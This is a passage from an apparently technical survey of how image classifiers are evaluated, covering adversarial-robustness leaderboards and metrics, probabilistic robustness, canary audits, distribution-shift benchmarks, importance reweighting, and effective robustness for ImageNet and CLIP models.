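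| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy by AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The leading model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. It uses MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to improve the network by 1.6 points. But an adapted attack, which replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network, so the apparent gain came from a weaker search by AutoAttack. RobustBench shows the same pattern for MeanSparse on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes,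 where robust accuracy is 44.78% under AutoAttack and the best known figure is 42.25%.

"Best known" here means the lowest figure that any attack has produced, because each figure is an upper bound and the lowest is the tightest. The leaderboard's maintainers invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, which RobustBench describes as complementary to AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, instead uses AutoAttack alone and so names the MeanSparse network as the most robust.

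Small differences on the leaderboard deserve little weight. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports figures about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's from running the attacks, without FAB, on a fixed quarter of the test images. The leaderboard's top two entries are only 0.6 points apart.

Some defences exploit the fixed goal of a standard attack, which is to make any other class score higher than the correct one. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines models with extra "dummy" classes, whose scores are the easiest to raise. A standard attack therefore stops searching once a dummy class outscores the correct one. The defender does not count the dummy class as an error, so the evaluation severely overestimates robustness.

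### Rankings at a single budget

AutoAttack reports robust accuracy at one budget. Scionis and colleagues argue that this makes rankings unstable, and recommend plotting robust accuracy against the budget. The five-point example illustrates the benefit of the curve, with model f answering "plus" above 0.2 and model g above −0.2.

| Budget | Robust accuracy of f | Robust accuracy of g |
|---|---|---|
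| 0.2 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 78% |
| 2.9 | 40% | 38% |

At a budget of 0.4 the models tie. At 0.2, g is ahead, and at 2.9, f is.

Scionis and colleagues get the whole curve from one run by using minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. They ran a pool of these attacks on 30 defended models. The smallest successful perturbation that any attack finds for each point gives a curve they call the attack frontier. They then used 17 of the models to choose smaller ensembles of attacks that come close to this frontier within a fixed number of passes through the model, and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 passes, the ensemble came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 test models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞.

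The improvement is smallest under ℓ∞, the norm most people use with AutoAttack. AutoAttack already scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 test models under that norm, with 100% meaning that it matched the frontier. Its lowest score was 93.7%, on an ImageNet model under ℓ2. The frontier is only the best result from a pool of attacks, so the true curve may be lower.

The evidence on rankings is stronger. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞. However, they saw only one pair of curves cross above the usual ℓ∞ budget, so most of the ImageNet reordering presumably happens at smaller budgets.

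They propose to rank models by the area under the curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each point as the best real one. This index gives a single ranking without a reference budget. The area is the average distance at which points fail, which is 2.444 for f and 2.442 for g. So f ranks marginally ahead, although g is perfect on clean data and f is not. About 96% of each area comes from the points at −3 and 3, which fail only at budgets of 2.8 or more, and a budget that large could change the correct answer for the other three points. The index therefore still depends on a choice of budgets and gives most weight to the large ones.

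### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Papers often report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and the two have different denominators. Suppose a model classifies 9,300 of 10,000 test points correctly, and still classifies 7,300 of those correctly under attack. Robust accuracy is 7,300 out of 10,000, or 73.0%. The attack success rate counts only points that the model initially got right, so it is 2,000 out of 9,300, or 21.5%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because the model got 700 points wrong before the attack.

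In general,

$$\text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

Robust accuracy measures performance on Q, while the attack success rate measures the drop from P to Q as a fraction of accuracy on P, so the two can rank models differently. A second model that gets 8,000 points right, and still gets 6,800 of them right under attack, has a lower robust accuracy than the first (68.0%) but also a lower attack success rate (15.0%).

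The same thing happened with two networks that Jung and Szyller trained with TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The first had a clean accuracy of 82.3%, a robust accuracy of 50.8% and an attack success rate of 38.2%. The second had lower clean and robust accuracy (79.9% and 49.8%) but also a lower attack success rate (37.7%). When attack success rate is reported without clean accuracy, a model can look better because it misclassifies more clean inputs.

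### How much each test point counts

In the worst-case test, each base point keeps its frequency in P. A base point fails if the model misclassifies even one version of it in the perturbation set, regardless of how many versions the set contains or how often the misclassified one would occur in use.

Testing each point at its worst is reasonable when somebody is looking for failures. Suppose the model misclassifies 0.1% of the versions of an image. An attacker who tries random versions has a 63% chance of finding a failure within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000, and using gradients usually makes the search much shorter. The attacker can then reuse that failure, so it matters little how rarely it would occur by accident.

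Robust accuracy doesn't account for how often attacks happen, which still matters when choosing a model. Bunzel compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones. On clean data, the defended models were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best undefended model, which reaches 99.5%, and 7.6 points less accurate than an undefended model with the same or a similar architecture.

These figures allow a rough calculation. Let a be the share of inputs that an attacker perturbs, picking them at random, and assume that the undefended model gets all of those wrong. With the leading RobustBench model as the defended one, the two accuracies are

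$$\text{defended: } 0.9368(1-a) + 0.7371a \qquad \text{undefended: } 0.995(1-a)$$

The defended model is more accurate overall only if a is above about 7.3%, which would be an unusually large amount of attack traffic for many uses. But the calculation gives all errors equal weight, and one error an attacker planned may do more harm than hundreds of accidental ones.

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised the more basic objection that few real attackers are limited to changes with a small norm. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter, for example, can crop it, rotate it or put a border around it, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of the original. Such attackers also don't have to start from a random base point. In the example with 10,000 points, an attacker who can choose what to submit may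 pick one of the 700 that the model gets wrong without any perturbation.

Talluri similarly criticizes tests that use a single norm, and evaluated ten RobustBench models on several kinds of perturbation. Compared with robust accuracy under ℓ∞ alone, average accuracy across all kinds was 12.3 points lower, and accuracy under the worst kind was 23.5 points lower. The direction of this result is more credible than its size, because the ten models did not include the top-ranked ones and the gap depends on the budgets the tester chooses. There is no way to convert an ℓ∞ budget into an equivalent ℓ1 budget.

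The objection is to the choice of perturbation set. A tester can replace the norm ball with a set of crops and rotations and still score each point at its worst. But given the objection, readers can't take 73.7% as the share of attacks that a model would withstand in use.

### Between the average and the worst case

If nobody is searching for failures, one bad version in a thousand may be acceptable. Probabilistic robustness allows for this with a tolerance, κ. A point passes if

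$$\Pr_{x' \sim \text{Unif}(U(x))}\big[f(x') \neq y\big] \le \kappa$$

where x' is a version drawn at random from the perturbation set. The score is the share of points that pass. An image with 0.1% of its versions misclassified fails the worst-case test but passes this one with a tolerance of 1%. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents the idea as a balance between average and worst-case performance.

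Mu and Lim object that the tolerance needs its own justification, and that developers can raise their scores by loosening it. They also note that random draws can't show for certain whether a point passes. Earlier researchers drew 100 versions per point and compared the observed error rate with κ. At that sample size, a point with a true error rate of 2% would pass a 1% tolerance about 40% of the time.

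They recommend an exact binomial test, which accepts a point only if the observed number of errors would be unlikely for an error rate above κ. For a tolerance of 1% and a significance level of 5%, a point needs 299 draws without an error. Even a point with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail this test about a quarter of the time. Taking more draws and allowing a few errors would reduce that risk.

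Their own proposal, tower robustness, does away with the threshold. It is the probability that the model is right on a random version of a random test point:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\Pr_{x' \sim \text{Unif}(U(x))}\big[f(x') = y\big]\Big]$$

The name comes from the tower law, by which averaging within groups and then across them gives the overall average. Tower robustness is ordinary accuracy on a distribution with random noise added to the inputs, so Q is again the same for every model.

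Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, define a measure that keeps an adversary but weakens it. For each point, the adversary chooses one distribution from a family, and chance then picks the version:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{u \in \mathcal{U}(x)} \Pr_{z\sim u}\big[f(z) \neq y\big]\Big]$$

If every distribution in the family puts all its probability on a single version of the test point, this is the adversarial risk. If the family has only one member, it is an average risk under random changes. The definition is useful for classifiers that add random noise to an input before answering, since an attacker can choose the input but not the noise.

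Model f from the five-point example shows how these measures compare for moves of up to 0.4. As before, random moves make f wrong only at 0.5 (one time in eight) and at 0.1 (five times in eight). If the weakened adversary can choose only whether a random move goes left or right, it can make f wrong a quarter of the time at 0.5 and every time at 0.1.

| Measure | Score of f |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic robustness, tolerance 20% | 98% |
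| Tower robustness | 97.5% |
| Adversary chooses left or right, chance chooses the distance | 95.5% |
| Probabilistic robustness, tolerance 1% | 88% |
| Robust accuracy (worst case) | 88% |

With a tolerance of 20%, probabilistic robustness is higher than the average accuracy under random moves, because it counts the point at 0.5 as a full success despite its errors. Mu and Lim make the same criticism in general terms, and derive a lower bound on tower robustness that avoids the problem. If a share s of points passes the binomial test with tolerance κ and significance level α, the bound is

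$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{s-\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

Looser settings now lower the guarantee, so a developer gains nothing by choosing them. With both settings at 0.1, the paper's default, even a model that passed on every point would get a guarantee of only 73.6%.

Mu and Lim computed such bounds for six training methods. The best on CIFAR-10 was a method that trains for probabilistic robustness, with a lower bound of just over 90.6%, which must come from stricter settings than the default. Adversarial training with PGD came second, at slightly above 80%. These figures are much higher than the robust accuracies on RobustBench, but they estimate how often a model is right under random perturbations, such as noise from a camera sensor, rather than worst-case ones. Mu and Lim consider the worst-case standard so strict that a low score on it is little guide to how a model will handle a new input. That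 is a fair point for sensor noise, but an average over random perturbations offers little reassurance against an attacker who can search for a harmful one.

### Points that are easier to attack than the average

Robust accuracy is also an average across points, so it can hide how weak the weakest ones are. In the five-point example, the point at 0.5 fails after a move of 0.3. If it failed after a move of 0.01 instead, f would still have a robust accuracy of 88% at a budget of 0.4. To expose such points, Jung and Szyller designed an audit with "canaries", a term from privacy research for records that an auditor plants in the training data.

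The auditor first trains a reference model and uses its gradients to estimate which training images lie closest to a decision boundary. The closest 1% (500 images on CIFAR-10) become canaries. The auditor leaves their pixels unchanged but gives each a false label, the wrong class that the reference model ranks highest. The auditor then trains the defended model on the altered data and counts a canary as learned if the model predicts its false label. Finally, the auditor uses a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 to try to change the prediction for each learned canary back to its original label, which Jung and Szyller call a recovery if it succeeds.

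They applied the audit to standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, which puts extra emphasis on examples the model gets wrong. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate on ordinary test points | Canaries learned | Recovered, of those learned | Recovered, of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% | 61.4% |
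| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |

Canaries were far easier to attack than ordinary test points, often with much smaller perturbation budgets. With adversarial training, the attack had already recovered 61% of the learned canaries at a budget of 4/255. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation misses systematic failures and that the audit distinguishes between defences with similar robust accuracies.

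The second conclusion depends on the denominator. Among learned canaries, TRADES looks by far the most resistant. As a share of all 500 canaries, its recovery rate is close to that of adversarial training, and MART's is the highest.

The first conclusion also needs care, because a recovery moves the model from a false answer to the correct one, while an ordinary adversarial example does the reverse. The image still looks like its original class, as do thousands of correctly labelled training images, so it is not surprising that a small perturbation is enough. One of Jung and Szyller's comparisons suggests that the false labels account for much of the effect. When they picked the canaries at random instead of near a boundary, the model learned only 67 of the 500 under adversarial training, but the attack still recovered 85% of those. The high recovery rate is therefore not evidence that the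 audit had located points that were weak to begin with. The rate was also measured on a model that the auditor had retrained on altered data, and whose clean accuracy was about three points lower than before.

Results for certified defences are easier to interpret. Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a majority vote over many noisy copies, and gives a radius within which the prediction should not change. The average radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, so the guarantees held, but for some images they covered only very small perturbations.

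Testers can look for a model's existing weak points with minimum-norm attacks, which already produce the smallest error-causing perturbation they can find for each ordinary test image. Reporting the budget at which the weakest 5% of initially correct images fail would show how easily the most vulnerable images can be attacked, using the model that people will use and unchanged labels.

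## Deployment shift and the data that stand for it

A tester can write down a perturbation set before running an attack. The deployment distribution is harder to specify because it depends on who uses the model and where, and usually nobody has a labelled sample of it in advance. Testers therefore measure performance on other data that they hope resemble it. Whether the resemblance is close enough depends on what changes between the clean distribution and deployment.

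### Covariate, label and concept shift

Covariate shift changes p(x), how often each input occurs, but not p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. (A covariate is an input variable.) For example, a model that predicts heart disease from age and blood tests might move to a hospital with older patients. A patient of a given age with given test results is still as likely to have the disease as before.

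Label shift changes the class frequencies, p(y), but not the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y). In an epidemic, pneumonia may become five times as common while X-rays of it look the same.

Concept shift changes p(y|x), so the same input has a different correct label or different label probabilities. If doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, a reading of 135 changes from normal to high.

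Label shift usually changes p(y|x) as well. Suppose a classifier flags the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, a third of the flagged patients have it (0.09 out of 0.27). When 50% have it, the share rises to 82% (0.45 out of 0.55), although neither the disease nor the labelling has changed.

Real cases often resist classification:

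- Suppose the patients at a new hospital are older, and older patients are more likely to have pneumonia than younger ones with the same X-ray. If the model's inputs include age, this is covariate shift. If the model sees only the X-ray, p(y|x) has changed and the same move is a concept shift.
- An epidemic may bring in more severe cases as well as more cases. The X-rays within the pneumonia class then look different, so this is not a pure label shift.
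- Two hospitals may seem to differ in p(y|x) only because their doctors test different patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that such "selective labels" can look like a change in p(y|x) when the true relationship is the same.

Several shifts can also occur together. According to *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), real datasets contain various natural shifts that may go unnoticed.

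### Substitutes for deployment data

Four kinds of test data commonly stand in for deployment, and each requires a different assumption about the samples that deployment will bring.

| Substitute | Example | What the tester assumes about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Re-collected test set | ImageNet-V2 | Inputs come from the same source and would pass the same human filter |
| Synthetic corruptions | ImageNet-C | Inputs are the old ones with known defects, in known proportions |
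| Held-out hospitals or cameras | Two datasets in WILDS | New sites differ from the training sites about as much as the held-out ones do |
| Later data | Satellite images in WILDS | Future changes resemble past ones |

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process that had produced its test images. They collected new photographs of a similar age from the same website, Flickr, and asked at least ten crowd workers whether each one showed its supposed category. Models' accuracy on the resulting 10,000 images, known as ImageNet-V2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test images. One of the best models fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

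Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Developers tuning their models to the old test images seemed a less likely explanation, because the models kept almost the same ranking and later models, which had had more opportunity for such tuning, lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. To test their conclusion, the researchers drew three test sets from the same pool of photographs according to selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its category.

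| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Even when all the images come from one source, the test result depends on how they are selected. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, but changing the selection rule changes accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the least and most accurate convolutional networks in the study, excluding the early model AlexNet.

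The rule meant to match the original was also flawed, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of selection frequency. If most photographs in the new pool are poor, one with a high score is more likely to have scored high by chance than an ImageNet photograph with the same score. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) works this out for a simplified case in which two parameters, α and β, describe the quality of the pool. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the "matched" set follows the ImageNet distribution, and the rest follows the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, 29% of the images would follow the unfiltered pool.

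When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore reflects how the replication chose its images, and ImageNet-V2 is weaker evidence that models are fragile than it first seemed.

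Synthetic corruptions avoid the problem of collecting comparable images by altering the old ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet test images at five severities each. They define corruption robustness as the average

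$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

where C is meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. In practice, the benchmark, ImageNet-C, gives every type equal weight. For each type, it adds up a model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, then averages the 15 ratios.

The weight given to each corruption can decide which model ranks higher. Error relative to AlexNet's averages 81.6% for VGG-19 with batch normalization and 84.7% for ResNet-18, so VGG-19 does better overall. But ResNet-18 does better on pixelated images (80% against 85%), frosted-glass blur and elastic distortion. It is therefore the better choice for a user whose images are mostly low-resolution enlargements. Robustness to such corruptions may or may not carry over to natural changes.

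Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected datasets in which the shift comes from real differences between places and times. In one of them, Camelyon17, a model looks for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that contributed no training data. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals in photographs from cameras at new locations. FMoW has satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes its shift as a mixture of changes in time and region.

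These are the most realistic of the four substitutes, but results from one held-out hospital may not carry over to another. The pneumonia classifier trained on NIH data, for example, did better at Indiana than at Mount Sinai, so its result at either hospital would have been a somewhat misleading forecast for the other. Later data have a similar limit. They show the effects of gradual change over the years they cover, but those years may not include anything like a new type of scanner or a sudden epidemic.

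### Estimating risk by reweighting

If deployment brings familiar inputs in new proportions, a tester may not need a new test set at all. The risk on Q is a weighted risk on P:

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_{x,y} q(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The importance weight, w = q/p, is how many times as common a sample is under Q as under P. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) cancels and w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so the tester needs inputs from Q but no labels. Under label shift, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), so the tester needs only the class frequencies under P and Q.

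In the five-point example, the shift raised the weight of the input 0.1 from 0.02 to 0.20, which gives w = 10. Since the model is wrong only on that input, its weighted error is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20. This matches the 80% accuracy found directly on Q.

Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for photographs or patient records, but a second classifier can estimate their ratio. The tester mixes equal numbers of inputs from P and Q and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives an input a probability g of coming from Q, the weight is g/(1 − g). At 0.1, an ideal classifier would give g = 0.20/0.22, or 0.909, which again gives a weight of 10.

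Reweighting fails where P has no data. Suppose the new site moves 0.10 of the probability from the input 3 to the input 0.15, which never occurs under P, and changes nothing else. The model answers "minus" at 0.15 and the correct answer is "plus", so its true error rate on Q is 0.02 + 0.10 = 12%. But the test data contain no sample at 0.15 to reweight, so the weighted error is still 2%. A tester who knew the weights would notice that their average over P is 0.90 instead of 1, a sign that a tenth of Q is missing. Such a gap is much harder to detect with photographs, where no two inputs are identical. If the test data contain only ordinary photographs, reweighting them cannot measure accuracy on pencil sketches.

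Even where P has some data, large weights make the estimate unstable. In a test set of 1,000 draws from P, about 20 will be at 0.1, and each counts ten times. The estimated error of 20% then has a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 29%. With 1,000 labelled draws from Q, the interval would be about 17.5% to 22.5%.

### When deployment labels are missing

Often the old data lack labels too. A hospital learns whether a patient had a certain heart problem only if a doctor ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston show how to estimate a model's risk at a new hospital from its unlabelled patients and the partly labelled patients of the old one. Let D be 1 if the old hospital recorded a patient's outcome and 0 if not, and let π(x) be the probability of recording it for patients with features x. Then

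$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\cdot \ell(f(x),y)\Big]$$

If patients over 80 are twice as common at the new hospital, and the old one tested only a quarter of them, each tested patient over 80 counts 2 × 4 = 8 times. The formula requires four assumptions:

- Among patients at the old hospital with the same recorded features, testing is unrelated to the outcome.
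- p(y|x) is the same at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the old hospital had some chance of a test.
- No kind of patient is more than some fixed number of times as common at the new hospital as at the old one. This rules out kinds of patient that the old hospital never saw.

The available data can partly check the third assumption but can't test either of the first two.

In practice, the tester has to estimate both the weights and π(x). Ulichney and Coston therefore combine the formula with a model that predicts the loss from a patient's features. The remaining bias depends on products of the errors in these estimates, so when the errors are small, the bias is much smaller than they are.

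They tried the method on intensive-care records, with one hospital as the source and three others as targets whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. With simulated outcomes, for which they knew the true risk, the method had the smallest bias at all three targets. A method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the risk, and by more as testing depended more on patients' features. With real outcomes, the true risk was unknown, but the estimates differed by method. For a blood marker of heart strain, the uncorrected error from the source hospital was well below the new method's estimate at two of the three targets.

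In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston broke one assumption at a time. Every method became increasingly biased when p(y|x) differed between populations, or when an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes. These conditions violate the two assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, so a hospital still needs medical reasons to believe those assumptions hold. A small labelled sample from the new site would help check the estimate.

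### Effective robustness

Once testers have shifted data with labels, they can report a model's level of performance or its drop from clean data, but both depend partly on how good the model is at the task in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, propose a comparison with other models of the same clean accuracy. Effective robustness is

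$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

where β is a trend fitted to models without any special robustness training. Suppose a model has 75% clean accuracy, and the trend predicts 60% on the shifted data for such models. If it actually scores 64%, its effective robustness is +4 points. The model has still lost 11 points, but models of its quality usually lose 15.

Taori and colleagues fitted β using 78 standard ImageNet models. They converted each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and then fitted a straight line.

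A positive score does not make a robustness method useful, because the method may lower accuracy on both clean and shifted data. If the model in the example had scored 82% on clean data and 68% on shifted data before its robustness training, the training would have lowered its accuracy on shifted data by 4 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on shifted data relative robustness. On a test that uses each model's worst result across several neighbouring video frames, models trained against adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

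Few models scored much above the trend on four test sets that other researchers had collected separately from ImageNet. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, and Taori and colleagues list gains of 1.1 to 2.1 points for them. More data did not always raise a model above the trend, since one trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below it.

### Accuracy-on-the-line

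Effective robustness makes sense only if a trend exists. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots accuracy on shifted data against clean accuracy for more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. After a transformation much like the logit, the points in many cases fall almost on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

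| Clean data and shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a re-collected version (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, earlier and later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, old and new locations, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line, hardly ever off it.

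Recht and colleagues had earlier offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each classifier a skill, s, and each image a difficulty, τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let the classifier be right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Averaging over images gives

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

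The transformed accuracy is a linear function of skill on both test sets, so the transformed accuracy on one set is a linear function of that on the other, whatever the means and variances. Suppose σ is 1 on both sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy scores 68.7% on the new set, and one with 90% scores 82.3%. The better classifier loses fewer points (7.7 against 11.3), but both are exactly on the line, so neither has effective robustness.

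A reliable line is also useful for prediction. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues fitted

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on the old images, so the formula predicts 66.7% on the new ones, and its actual score was 67.0%. This is a weak test, because ResNet-152 was among the models used to fit the line. A tester needs labels for the shifted data to measure the accuracy of enough models to fit the line once, and can then forecast the accuracy of new models from clean data alone. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) removes the need for shifted labels in favourable cases. It compares how often pairs of networks give the same answer on clean and on shifted data, which requires no labels. If that relationship is also linear, it indicates that the relationship between the accuracies is linear too.

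But a line that fits one shift may not fit another. Miller and colleagues found models with 95% clean accuracy that scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the tissue samples from a new hospital. The simple model's single skill is not enough to describe these classifiers. Some may rely more than others on the colour of a hospital's stains, a difference that would hardly affect their clean accuracy. Even when average accuracy follows a line, accuracy on subpopulations within the shifted data may not.

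Models with higher clean accuracy can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. A tester therefore has to establish the trend between clean and shifted accuracy for the shift being tested before reporting a departure from it.

### Models trained on web-scale data

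Researchers established these trends mostly with models whose training and clean test data came from the same dataset. That is no longer typical. CLIP, for example, learns from images and captions from the web and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. In early comparisons, CLIP models had far higher effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that this result depends on the choice of P. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was drawn from YFCC. In each case, the models trained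 on the other dataset scored lower on the clean test, so the trend predicted lower accuracy for them on the shifted data, which they exceeded more easily.

Their remedy is a trend with two clean accuracies, one for each training source:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta = w_1 \operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + w_2 \operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) + b$$

For models trained on LAION, a much larger web collection, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from +5.96 points to zero. The fit also improved, with R² on ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions of objects) rising from 0.216 to 0.982. Some publicly available CLIP models that were not used in the fit still had effective robustness of +7.5 points on ImageNet-R, down from +39.8.

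The second clean test arguably removes part of what it should measure. A test set drawn from LAION contains drawings as well as photographs, so a model's score on it already reflects some skill with drawings. Whether to adjust for that skill depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone choosing a classifier for sketches wants the model that is best at sketches, however it was trained, but predicting how a model will handle a style absent from its training data requires knowing what that data contained.

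Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues settled that question for renditions by training new CLIP models (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They built a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, then trained each model on 57 million images, varying the mix of the two. The scores below come from test sets from which they had also removed images in the wrong style.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
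|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on them fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions therefore came from having seen renditions in training. An earlier study had removed near-duplicates of several test sets from LAION, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found at least 11 million renditions in the remaining data. The experiment covers only one kind of shift, and models trained on far less data than today's, although the effect was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images.

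Synthetic corruptions have the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures in LAION that resemble those in ImageNet-C. They designed six stranger distortions to replace them, including mosaics made of other pictures, bent vertical lines, and a chequerboard of light and dark squares. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new set is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40. The new set also separates models better. The accuracy of nine models trained on web data had a standard deviation of about 27 points on it, compared with about 10 on other common shifted test sets.

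Li, Klein and colleagues also treat the new set's greater difficulty as evidence that it is less familiar. This is less convincing, because a distortion can be hard just because it hides the object, and they tuned the strongest versions until either people or a chosen model could only guess. The images are so artificial that they rarely occur on the web, but they rarely occur in deployment either. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of how models cope with unfamiliar images, but its scores are a poor guide to error rates in any particular use.

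Current papers often keep the older division between familiar and shifted test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still treats ImageNet as the familiar distribution for CLIP, and treats ImageNet-V2, sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because ImageNet models misclassify them) as shifted. When a model's training data is private, outsiders can't check whether this division is right for that model. They can still report its accuracy on each set, but have no sound basis for calling the result generalization to unseen kinds of data.

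### Other severities and other shifts

A test set also fixes how strong a shift is. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that performs well at one strength also performs well at the next. They added random noise to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ten levels. The standard deviation of the noise rose by 0.08 per level, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They trained models only on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve generalization. The table shows results for the models that did best at level 4 under three of the methods, all with the same small network.

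| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
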